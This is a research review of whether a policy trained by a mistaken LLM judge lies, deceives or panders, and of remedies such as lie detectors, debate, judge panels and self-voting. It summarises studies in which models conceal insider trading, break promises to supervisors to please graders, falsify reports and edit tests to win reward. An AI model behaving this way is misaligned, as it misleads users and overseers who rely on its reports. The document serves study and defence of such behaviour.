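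expected utility of its policy ≤ expected utility of the alternative, with those outcomes fixed,

and if no smaller set of outcomes or situations would be enough. The second requirement excludes side effects.

If a judge is wrong about all fruit and half of 100 questions are about fruit, a policy that answers falsely only on fruit earns an average reward of 1, while an honest policy earns 0.5. The honest policy would also earn 1 if approval were guaranteed on all 50 fruit questions, but less if it were guaranteed on fewer. Compared with the honest policy, the first policy therefore intends to win approval on exactly the fruit questions, since the honest policy already gets approval on the others. This result depends on the alternative policy. If the alternative is to answer everything falsely, the same calculation picks out the 50 questions that are not about fruit.

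These calculations assume that the policy pursues reward, which is what an experimenter would need to find out.

### What training rewards and what the model aims at

Hofstätter and colleagues assume that their fruit policies give false answers to satisfy the judge. They argue that because the models were trained to be rated truthful, the models intend to be rated truthful, and that a model that knowingly says something false for that purpose is deceiving. They call this argument informal and leave a proper test of intention to later work. Their main claim is that the models lie, rather than that they deceive.

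The objection is that satisfying the judge is the goal of the training process, and the finished model may not share it. Suppose an experimenter replaces the mistaken judge with one that accepts every answer and trains the starting model again. The model would probably keep saying "round", since nothing would reward it for changing. This would show only that the training process responds to the judge. It would not test the intention of the model that already says "square", because that model played no part in the experiment.

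Training that policy further wouldn't show what it aims at either, because the result doesn't depend on that aim. When the judge accepts every answer, the rewards give GRPO no learning signal, so the policy keeps saying "square". A penalty for moving away from the original model might bring back "round", though.

Ward and colleagues discuss an agent whose aim clearly differed from what its training rewarded. Other researchers had trained it to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so by the intention test it had never intended to get the coin. A second agent, trained with coins in many different places, did change course when a coin appeared in front of it.

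If the judge is wrong about fruit throughout training, saying the opposite of the truth about fruit always wins approval, so the policy can learn to do this without aiming for approval. The informal argument that the model is trying to satisfy the judge is also weakest for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which supplied the best examples of lying but presumably never received a reward from the judge.

### Guaranteeing approval to the finished policy

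A fairer test changes the policy's prompt and leaves its weights alone. Ward and colleagues tried this on GPT-4. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Its answer changed once help was guaranteed, which suggests that it had intended to get the user to seek help.

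For the fruit policy, the prompt could state that the judge will accept any answer. If the policy switched to "round", that would be some evidence that it had said "square" to get approval. If it still said "square", the result would be harder to interpret, because both answers earn 1 once approval is certain, and a policy that aims only for approval has no reason to switch. The war game has no such tie, since the signaller gains by switching to honesty once the opponent is certain to hold back. When Ward and colleagues infer intentions from behaviour, they have to assume that an agent breaks ties in favour of the alternative.

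An experimenter could break the tie with a small bonus for agreeing with the passage, worth less than the judge's approval. A policy that aims at approval should say "square" to win approval when offered only the bonus, and "round" to collect the bonus when approval is also guaranteed. A policy that ignores approval should respond to the bonus the same way in both cases.

An added sentence can also change an answer for reasons unrelated to the model's intent. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A naive reading of the test would be that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. With the fruit policy, even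 two unrelated examples in the prompt made answers more truthful, so the experimenter should compare the guarantee with an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

### A judge that was already wrong

Even if the policy does give the false answer to get the judge's approval, it may not be deceiving the judge, because the judge already held the false belief. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deception, which requires the deceiver to cause the false belief.

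Many philosophers would also count causing someone to *keep* a false belief they would otherwise have lost as deception. This fits the war game, where the opponent already has good reason to think the signaller is strong, and a weak signaller that defends prevents it from learning otherwise. The apple judge's weights, however, don't change while the policy trains, so it will go on believing that apples are square whether the policy says "square" or "round".

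Ward and colleagues prove that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome that would happen under all its available policies. The judge's belief about apples is such an outcome, so the policy does not intentionally cause it. But the policy can intentionally cause the judge's verdict, which is all the first of the three conditions requires. Under the three conditions, the policy can therefore count as deceiving the judge about apples, though most people would probably call this pandering.

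The policy might have caused the judge to form some other false belief. The judge may come to believe that the policy's answer is correct, but this follows so directly from the false belief it already held that it adds little. It might also come to think that the policy is reliable, but a judge that scores one answer at a time need not form any view about that.

Some philosophers add that a deceiver must use evidence to produce the false belief. On this view, giving someone a drug that makes them believe in vampires is not deceiving them. The judge that accepted a lone curly bracket as the solution to a maths problem seems more like the drugged person than like someone who weighed misleading evidence.

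A child who asks the trained policy about apples could acquire a false belief. But Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision can influence the outcome and the outcome can influence its utility. If the policy's utility is the judge's approval, the child's belief doesn't affect that utility, so the false belief would be a side effect. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would still want the fire if something else were certain to destroy the car, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

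A policy could therefore intend to win the approval of a judge whose false belief it did not cause, and unintentionally give the child a false belief.

### Four ways to misread a false answer

A system that flips coins can also produce what looks like deception. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives an example in which one coin decides whether the system will trade on inside information and another decides whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system trades and doesn't admit it, but this happens by chance, not because of the effect that concealment has on the user.

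Shkolnikov describes four mistakes that researchers can make when they infer a deceptive mechanism from an output. The fruit examples here are additions.

- *Deferred commitment* means treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice or reason. If a policy says "square" and then explains that it wanted the judge's approval, it writes the explanation after reading its own answer and the follow-up question. It may be making up a reason that had no influence on the answer.
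- *Selection misattribution* means treating a sampled answer as the one the model preferred. A policy that gives "round" a probability of 90% and "square" 10% will sometimes say "square".
- *Utility misattribution* means assuming that a model prefers a false answer because of the advantage of misleading someone. The policy may prefer "square" because it misread the passage or because it contradicts every passage about fruit.
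- *Emergence misattribution* means treating a deceptive strategy as the model's own invention when it came from the prompt or the training data. A policy fine-tuned on false answers that GPT-4 wrote has simply received them from its training data.

Shkolnikov ran experiments on each mistake with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one experiment, the prompt told the model to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The runs were identical up to that point, so no run could contain a hidden choice of its own. When the model later had to reveal its choice, the answers were spread over all ten options. But when the prompt named the secret choice, the model gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. The fruit policy's replies to "Are you sure?" need similar caution, because they show what the model favours after reading that question rather than what it held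 when it first answered.

In another experiment, the models read a log and answered a yes-or-no question about it. They sometimes gave the false answer even when they assigned the true one a higher probability. The sampling rule left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and about one in five responses in those cases was false. With a fruit policy, the experimenter can avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities of "round" and "square" before sampling.

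The most relevant experiment varied what the recipient knew. The model played Alpha, a simulated trader who had used inside information and had to report to a manager. The models favoured concealment more when the manager didn't already know the source of the trade, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. Concealment brought no financial gain in this condition. The effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen on questions such as whether non-public information had reached Alpha, but only 8 points and 1 point on negatively framed questions.

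The purpose of the concealment was less clear. Giving Alpha the goal of maximising returns made concealment more likely, even when concealment would lose Alpha the gains. A model pursuing the stated goal should have become more willing to confess in that case. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because checks of whether the models had understood the payoffs fell below the required standard.

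The last experiment tested where the strategy came from. One prompt gave the model a motive for concealment, and another also told it to present the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding this instruction raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. The motive alone therefore did not have the same effect as the full strategy, though models might still work out such strategies in other situations.

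Shkolnikov concludes that none of the experiments identifies a deceptive objective that originated in the model. That conclusion matters less for the fruit policy, where we already know that the false answers came from training on the judge's verdicts. Shkolnikov's definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside the system, so the origin of the strategy is relevant to whether the model has its own aims, but not to whether it deceives anyone.

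The experiment with the manager would be easy to adapt. The prompt could describe the judge either as still believing that apples are square or as having since learned that they are round. If the policy aims for the judge's approval, its preference for "square" should be weaker in the second case. If the preference is only slightly weaker, the policy might have a fixed habit of answering "square", or it might not treat the prompt as true.

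### Planting opposite beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues fine-tune the model on documents about its grader rather than relying on the prompt. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In one of their examples, a model that noticed a test in its prompt reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

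They applied the method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused version of OpenAI o3's reinforcement learning run, which had no safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained two copies on opposite sets of documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

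At an early checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 40% of the time, and the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty broke it 24% of the time. At a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a second task, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the gap was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

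The documents have to give the grader and another party opposite preferences because a model may infer one party's wishes from another's. If it learns only that the grader rewards completion, it might break the promise because it assumes its developers want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues saw this in preliminary experiments with a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After the model read that EU law required a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership must support the law. With opposite preferences, a model that followed the leadership would have produced the reverse of the 87% and 9% result.

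Tests of coding style count against another possible explanation, that later checkpoints are simply better at absorbing documents and acting on them. Across 14 evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users, leadership or EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other parties, the checkpoints' tendency to follow one over the other changed comparatively little during training.

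The researchers also tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each of which they had trained to please one party: the grader, the user or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured party each time. On three other evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already tended to.

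The closest evidence on training with a mistaken judge comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks with a flawed reward. The models learned to earn the reward by editing the tests that checked their programs. On one coding-style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose after this training from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. A flawed reward can therefore make a model more sensitive to what it believes the grader wants, but the size of the effect varies greatly between the two models.

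### Applying the method to a fruit policy

The same method could show whether a policy trained by the fruit judge aims at approval. The documents should describe a mistake on a subject where the policy still answers truthfully, such as rivers, so that an existing habit of answering falsely doesn't hide the effect of the new belief. One copy of the policy would learn that graders reward false answers about rivers while developers want true ones, and the other would learn the reverse. Both would then answer questions about rivers with the relevant passage in the prompt.

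A policy that aims at approval should give false answers in the first copy and true ones in the second. One that has only learned to say the opposite about fruit should give true answers in both. The documents should describe only what graders reward. If they included examples of models giving false answers, the policy could imitate those examples. They also shouldn't make false claims about rivers, because the policy might come to believe them.

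The experimenter should run the same procedure on a policy trained against the clean judge. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader to some extent, so a gap in the fruit policy could have existed before training against the mistaken judge. The difference between the two policies' gaps would measure how much the mistaken judge added to that preference.

A null result would be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and models did not always recall the planted beliefs during a task. A small policy may also have no useful concept of a grader. Reinforcement learning can favour answers that a grader approves of even if the policy has no representation of the grader, and Højmark and colleagues would not call such a policy reward-seeking.

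A positive result would show that approval influences the answer, but not whether the policy deceives anyone, or whom. In the o3 experiment, the model misled a supervisor by breaking a promise in order to satisfy a separate grader. With the fruit judge, the system giving approval would also be the one supposedly deceived.

### Definitions without intention

Some definitions of deception don't require intention. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, base theirs on theories of animal signalling. They call a signal deceptive if it leads the receiver to act in a way that benefits or could benefit the sender, the action is rational given what the receiver believes, and that belief conflicts with the sender's. They explicitly allow the receiver to be an evaluation system.

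The apple judge easily fits the definition. It believes apples are square, so it reasonably accepts the answer "square", and the policy receives a reward. The definition doesn't require establishing what the policy intends, but it still requires the policy to believe something different.

Chen and colleagues also give three observable signs that a falsehood works as a strategy rather than an ordinary error. The falsehood becomes more likely as it benefits the sender more, recurs reliably in similar situations, and measurably influences what the receiver believes and does. The fruit experiment can test most of this by comparing policies trained by the mistaken and clean judges, asking new fruit questions, and swapping "square" for "round" to see how the verdict changes. The swap would show an effect on the judge's action, though not on its belief about apples.

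The definitions disagree about who is deceived. The table assumes a policy that says apples are square and believes they are round.

| Definition | Does it deceive the judge about apples? | Does it deceive a child who asks later? |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionally causing a false belief | No, the judge already had the belief | Only if the policy aims at the child's belief |
| Intentionally causing a false belief or its continuation | No, a true answer would not change the belief | Only if the policy aims at the child's belief |
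| The three conditions in Sahbane and colleagues | Yes, if the policy aims at the verdict | Only if the policy aims at the child's decision |
| The functional definition in Chen and colleagues | Yes | Only if the child's action could benefit the policy |

Some philosophers accept that a person can deceive by accident, while others call accidental cases "misleading" and reserve "deception" for intentional ones. The difference is minor for someone deciding whether to let children use the policy, since the child ends up with the same false belief either way. A functional definition of deception is also easier to apply, because experimenters don't first have to establish what a model aims at.

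Intention matters more for predicting what the policy will do in new circumstances. A policy that aims at approval should start calling apples round, without further training, once it learns that the judge has been corrected. It might also start giving false answers about rivers if it learned that the judge was wrong about them. A policy with a fixed habit would keep calling apples square until further training changed it, but it would still tell the truth about rivers.

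## Changing the judge or the training so that true answers win

If someone knows that the judge wrongly believes apples are square, they can correct the judge or show it the right answers. A false belief that nobody has noticed is harder to fix. Researchers have tried several ways of making true answers win without a full answer key, though most of these target a careless judge, which could work out the right answer but accepts a wrong one because it looks plausible. Checking more carefully doesn't obviously help a judge that believes apples are square, because it would still arrive at "square".

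### Adding more judges

In Zhou's experiment, a policy learned to get more of its wrong maths answers past the judge without becoming more accurate. An obvious response is to add more judges. Zhou had models from three families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) score the trained policy's answers, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. This panel still passed 55% of the wrong answers. Llama alone passed 57%, so the other two judges rejected few of the wrong answers that Llama accepted. If the three judges had erred independently, the panel would have passed about 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or 47%.

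Zhou argues that all three judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, and that training makes wrong answers look more plausible, so every judge accepts more of them. This affects any voting rule, including majority vote, under which an extra vote to accept can never cause a rejection. Training the policy on the panel's verdicts raised the share of its wrong answers that the panel passed from 41% to 73%. A larger judge that played no part in the training passed 85%, up from 56%.

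A panel could still help with a planted belief, because the experimenter can plant it in one judge and leave the others alone. Suppose one judge believes that apples are square and two ordinary judges don't. Under a majority vote, "round" wins by two to one. Under the strict rule, no answer about the shape of apples gets a reward, because the mistaken judge rejects "round" and the others reject "square". The strict rule would therefore prevent the ordinary judges from correcting the mistaken one, even though it seems the safer choice against careless judges.

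The majority vote fails if most of the judges share the false belief, as they did with the capitals of former states. Yue and Vance trained policies on the majority verdict of five judges, set to accept 35% of the untrained model's answers. The panel rejected ten or eleven of the twelve right training answers about former states, and the policies then refused to name 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the other former-state capitals they had known before training.

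### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found that requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's was much more effective. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the trained policy's wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was only told to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer if uncertain. The model and the problems were the same, and the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. A Llama judge improved similarly, to a false-positive rate of 3.5%.

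The judge could evidently solve the problems, but seeing an answer made it more likely to accept that answer. Zhou also tried having the judge solve each problem before seeing the policy's answer, and accepting the answer only if it exactly matched the judge's. When used as the training reward, this method accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over two rounds in three runs. It stopped the policy from fooling the judge but hardly changed the policy's accuracy at maths.

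A simple bound limits how often such a judge can accept a wrong answer. Let *t* be the true answer, *a* the policy's answer and *s* the answer the judge reaches on its own.

1. The judge accepts only if *s* = *a*.
2. If the policy is wrong, *a* ≠ *t*. Whenever the judge accepts a wrong answer, it follows that *s* ≠ *t*, so the judge has also got the question wrong.
3. The judge therefore can't accept wrong answers more often than it gets those questions wrong itself:

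false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy.

Accuracy here means the judge's accuracy on the questions the policy got wrong. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, so the limit is 0.07. The measured rate of 0.012 is lower because the judge and the policy seldom made the same mistake. The argument assumes that *s* is independent of *a*. The rate of 0.719 is ten times the limit, so asking the judge to solve the problem was not enough to make its verdict independent of what it was shown.

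This limit gives no protection on facts the judge has wrong. A judge that believes apples are square has an accuracy of 0 on questions about their shape, so the limit allows a false-positive rate of up to 1 − 0 = 1. The judge writes "square" as its own answer, then accepts "square" from the policy and rejects "round". Writing its own answer first would, if anything, make its mistaken verdicts more consistent.

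An average over all subjects can hide one that the judge always gets wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 questions are about fruit, and the judge gets all of those wrong but 93% of the others right. If the policy starts with 2 errors on fruit and 18 elsewhere, the judge's accuracy on those 20 questions is about 0.84. The limit, which is one minus that accuracy, is then only 0.16, although it is already 1 for the fruit questions alone. Once training has made all ten fruit answers false, the overall limit rises to 0.40, and it reaches 1 if the policy then corrects its errors on other subjects.

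Reversed labels may be an exception, because they teach a judge to give wrong verdicts on other people's answers without necessarily changing its own answers. A judge trained that way might read "Apples are round" and still write "round" as its own answer. If a program then compared the two answers, the policy would be rewarded for the truth. A judge trained on thousands of documents about square apples would presumably write "square". I know of no reason to expect the same result from both methods of planting a belief, and testing both would take few resources.

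Even for ordinary mistakes, committing to an answer first helps only if the judge is good enough at the task. Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 candidate programs, then compared the share of chosen programs that the judges approved with the share that passed hidden tests. When judges committed to their own solution first, the gap fell from 0.378 to 0.227 for a judge with 8 billion parameters but rose from 0.588 to 0.637 for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also works best where a program can easily compare two answers exactly, as with numbers but not essays.

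### Rewarding the policy's own majority answer

Another option is to remove the judge. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, training treated that answer as correct. If fewer agreed, only "I don't know" earned a reward, half as much as an accepted answer. The procedure needs no labels during training and requires generating 24,000 short answers, whereas a judge has to score up to 30,720 in every run.

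Training policies on their own vote worked about as well as training them with the answer key. On a scale where 100 means every answer is right, they scored 0.2 points lower on new questions (95% interval from 1.1 lower to 0.7 higher). They also refused questions about only 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known, compared with 82% and 98% under a strict judge. Policies trained with more knowledgeable judges scored slightly higher than those trained on the vote, by 2.0 points when the judge was a much stronger model and by 3.1 points when the judge could see the reference answer.

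The vote failed where the policy was overconfident. For Qwen on one set of trivia questions, an answer had to appear in about 29 of the 32 samples before it was right half the time. With the cut at 20, training rewarded many answers that were more likely wrong than right, and the policy scored 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Raising the cut to 27 fixed this, but the method still requires a small labelled sample to show that the cut needs raising.

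This remedy works unusually well against a planted belief. A policy that answers "round" 95% of the time will almost always give that answer in at least 20 of 32 samples, so "round" is rewarded without any input from the mistaken judge. The policy gets the correct answer from its earlier training and from the passage.

The same procedure also preserves mistakes the policy already makes. If the policy gives a particular wrong answer 70% of the time, that answer meets the threshold in about 87% of cases. The obvious danger is widespread misconceptions, which the policy and the judge may both have learned from the same text. If an experimenter collects the votes after the policy has already been trained against a mistaken judge, "square" may win.

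### Letting two models argue in front of the judge

In debate, two models defend opposite answers and the judge decides between them. This is one of the few remedies that researchers have tested on judges who start out wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics and arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Judges then chose between two more specific statements, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

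The accuracy of human judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, whether right or wrong, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Language models gained much less. Debate gave them no comparable improvement in most settings, and none of the panel methods significantly raised their accuracy. Results were mixed even without an induced false belief: GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although chance could explain that fall. When copies of one model discussed a question, outnumbered judges who were right switched to the wrong answer more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong switched to the right one. The opposite happened in panels of different models.

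An earlier study with human judges had less encouraging results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Debate raised the sceptics' accuracy from 62% to 69%, but a single adviser raised it from 59% to 64%, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. The sceptics' starting accuracy was also only about two points below the mainstream group's. The study is therefore a fairly weak test of correcting a false belief, because the sceptics' general outlook evidently didn't make them wrong about most of the individual claims.

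Neither study trained a policy on the verdicts. A debater could quote the passage to the apple judge, but the judge has already read it. Debate would probably be most effective at correcting a belief planted in the prompt, since models often abandon such beliefs when argued with. It would probably be least effective for a belief planted through thousands of documents, which Slocum and colleagues found much harder to argue away.

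### Sending suspected lies to a better judge

A policy that says "square" while representing apples as round may have evidence of the mismatch in its activations. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used such evidence to decide which answers should get an expensive check. They built 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an internal log records that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

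The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a detector on a small share of the examples (5%) with trusted labels. The detector is a simple classifier that reads the original model's activations as it processes an answer.
2. Let a cheap labeller compare the two answers in each remaining example, but send any answer the detector flags to a better labeller.
3. Train the policy on the resulting preferences.

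Cundy and Gleave simulated both labellers with fixed probabilities. A lie beat the true answer 73% of the time when the detector missed it and about 12% of the time when the detector caught it. The cheap labeller therefore resembles a mistaken judge, and the incentive to lie remains wherever the detector fails. They acknowledge this and ask when training produces honesty anyway.

How often the policies lied depended on the detector's *true-positive rate*, the share of lies it catches. With GRPO, policies lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector caught 60 to 70% of lies, but were mostly honest when it caught over 90%. DPO kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detection rates.

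Training failed at 70% even though most of the labels still favored the true answer. If the detector catches 70% of lies, the lie wins 73% of the pairs where it is missed and 12% of those where it is caught, or about 30% overall (0.3 × 0.73 + 0.7 × 0.12). Random errors at that rate would probably have slowed training without reversing it. But these errors occurred mostly where the detector missed the lie, and a policy that writes its own answers during training can find that pattern. DPO trains on answers from another source, which gives the policy much less opportunity to find it.

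A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model also helped. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that when the detector caught about 68% of lies, strengthening the penalty reduced lying from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. This works because the starting model was honest. If the starting model already said that apples are square, the penalty would keep the trained model saying so.

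### Do lie detectors keep up with larger models?

A larger policy might be better at finding what the detector misses, but its activations might also be easier to read. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with Llama models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, adjusting the penalty so that every policy moved about equally far from its starting point.

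With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, the share of answers that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters showed a similar but noisier trend at high detection rates. This improvement would not be expected from the reward models, since at lower detection rates the larger ones were better at learning the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute it partly to the larger models being more honest before reinforcement learning began. The 14% was their best result, and they did only a few runs at the largest size.

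They also tested a simpler version that penalises every flagged answer and doesn't need a better labeller. When the detector caught at least 90% of lies, this version left roughly 10 to 20% of answers deceptive and undetected, similar to the full procedure. Training the detector still required trusted labels.

The main practical problem was false alarms. A detector trained on a different dataset from the policy flagged more than 30% of truthful answers from Qwen models at a detection rate of 90%. Detectors trained on other models' answers also did badly on the model's own answers. In one such setting with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they flagged more than half of the truthful answers.

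When the judge has a planted false belief about fruit, the detector's training data matters. The judge's labels on fruit would teach the detector that "round" is the lie, but labels on other subjects, where the judge is right, might teach it to recognise falsehoods in general. Some evidence supports this, since detectors trained on a few hundred simple true and false statements transferred reasonably well to the conversations in the main experiment, though with more false alarms. If such a detector also worked on fruit, it could correct the judge on a subject for which nobody had supplied the truth.

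The method depends on some model still representing the answer as false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a lie detector has no lie to detect if training has changed the model's belief. They trained 13 models to hide something, checked in the models' written reasoning that they still knew it, and tested four detectors. The three that used activations or output probabilities fell from a typical accuracy of 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on these models, where 0.5 is chance. A monitor that read the reasoning scored 0.82, though Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed what they were hiding.

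The labelling procedure partly avoids this problem by reading the original model's activations, which may still represent "square" as false even if the policy has come to believe that apples are square. The activations would not reveal a misconception that the original model shared with the judge.

### Removing the incentive, or blocking the result

Older proposals change the training itself. Sahbane and colleagues tested two of them on small games. One of them, *path-specific objectives*, removes the deceiver's influence on its target during training. In the war game, the opponent's decision to attack no longer depends on whether the signaller defends or retreats. The signaller can gain only the point for acting according to its type, so it learns to defend when strong and retreat when weak.

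This fails when influencing the other party is the whole task. In another game, a sender sees a number and reports a number to a receiver, who bets on what the sender saw. The sender scores when the bet is right, but in one round out of ten it would score more if the receiver bet on a particular wrong number. If the sender's influence on the receiver is removed, its reports don't affect its score, so it learns nothing.

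Training on a judge's verdicts resembles the game with the bet. If the verdict no longer depends on the answer, the policy gains nothing by calling apples "square" instead of "round", but it also gains nothing by answering correctly on any other subject. It would keep calling apples round because the training would not change its behavior. The method could be useful only if the policy had another source of reward, such as a program that checks some of its answers.

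*Shielding* permits influence but blocks deceptive policies. Training starts with a policy known to be safe. Before training adopts a policy that scores better, a program checks whether that policy would meet the three conditions for deception in any possible situation. In both games, shielding produced the best honest policy.

The check is easy in a game with few situations and known facts. For a language model, it would require knowing the true answer and having a reliable test of the policy's beliefs and aims. An experimenter who had the true answers could use them as the reward and skip the shield. A policy that sincerely believed apples were square would also pass, because the check tests only for deception.

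### Choosing which answers an expert should check

Expert labels are expensive, so it matters which answers the experts check. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) considers a judge that scores a few rare outputs too highly. An expert who checks typical answers will seldom see those outputs, but training on the judge's scores will make them common.

Their method, *envelope sampling*, selects outputs that training might produce. It samples each output in proportion to the highest probability that any model would give it after training on a reward function within a certain distance of the judge's. In practice, they can sample from a model trained on the current judge and keep the rarer outputs more often. Experts label the sample, and the experimenter corrects the judge before the real training begins.

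One of their experiments used a judge much like the apple judge. A user stated a wrong answer to a trivia question, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model could choose only the right answer or the user's. It chose the wrong one 3.1% of the time before being optimised for the judge's reward and 37.7% of the time afterwards. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on typical answers, but was 2.1% when envelope sampling was used to choose the 256 labels.

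Typical answers helped so little because Dandapanthula and colleagues replaced the judge's score only for the exact answers that had labels. Labelling the right answer left the wrong one with its inflated score, and collecting a label for every wrong answer took more than 14,000 typical samples, compared with about 450 from the envelope.

They also tried a repair that generalises. For a model that writes clinical notes, they had another model rewrite the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. The original judge rewarded notes for recording vital signs such as blood pressure, and some notes invented them. With eight typical notes as the basis for the correction, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training. With eight notes from the envelope, it fell to 1.0%. (A language model supplied the expert labels in this experiment,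 so it doesn't show how well the method would work with doctors.)

Typical answers reveal more when the judge's false belief is planted. The apple judge rejects "round", the answer the policy nearly always gives, so one expert label on a question about apples is enough to expose the mistake. Correcting only the score for "round" would still leave "square" rewarded, while telling the judge that apples are round would fix both scores. How the judge is corrected may therefore matter more here than which answers the expert labels.

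The expert has to see a question about fruit. If only one question in a thousand is about fruit, a random sample of 256 has about a 23% chance of including at least one. The theory behind envelope sampling also assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's, so it suits a judge with a few rare errors better than one that is wrong about half of its training questions.

### What each remedy needs

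Of these experiments, only the debate studies began with a judge that held a false belief about chosen facts, so most of the last column of the table below is inference.

| Remedy | Source of truth it needs | Likely effect on a planted belief |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of judges | Other judges without the belief | A majority can outvote it, but a strict panel also rejects the truth |
| Judge answers first | The judge's own knowledge | None if the belief shapes its answers; possibly useful with reversed labels |
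| Policy's own majority vote | The policy's answers before training | Removes the judge's belief but keeps the policy's own mistakes |
| Debate | An opponent with good evidence, and a judge who responds to it | Some correction in people, unreliable in language models |
| Lie detector with a better labeller | Trusted labels, and a labeller who knows the answer | Could correct it if the detector misses few lies |
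| Lie detector that penalises flagged answers | Trusted labels, perhaps on other subjects | Could correct it if the detector transfers to the mistaken subject |
| Path-specific objectives | None | Removes the reward for the falsehood, along with everything the judge could teach |
| Shielding | The true answers, and tests of belief and intention | Blocks deceptive policies in principle, but lets sincere errors through |
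| Envelope sampling | Expert labels on selected answers | Finds the rewarded falsehoods; the repair must cover the whole belief |
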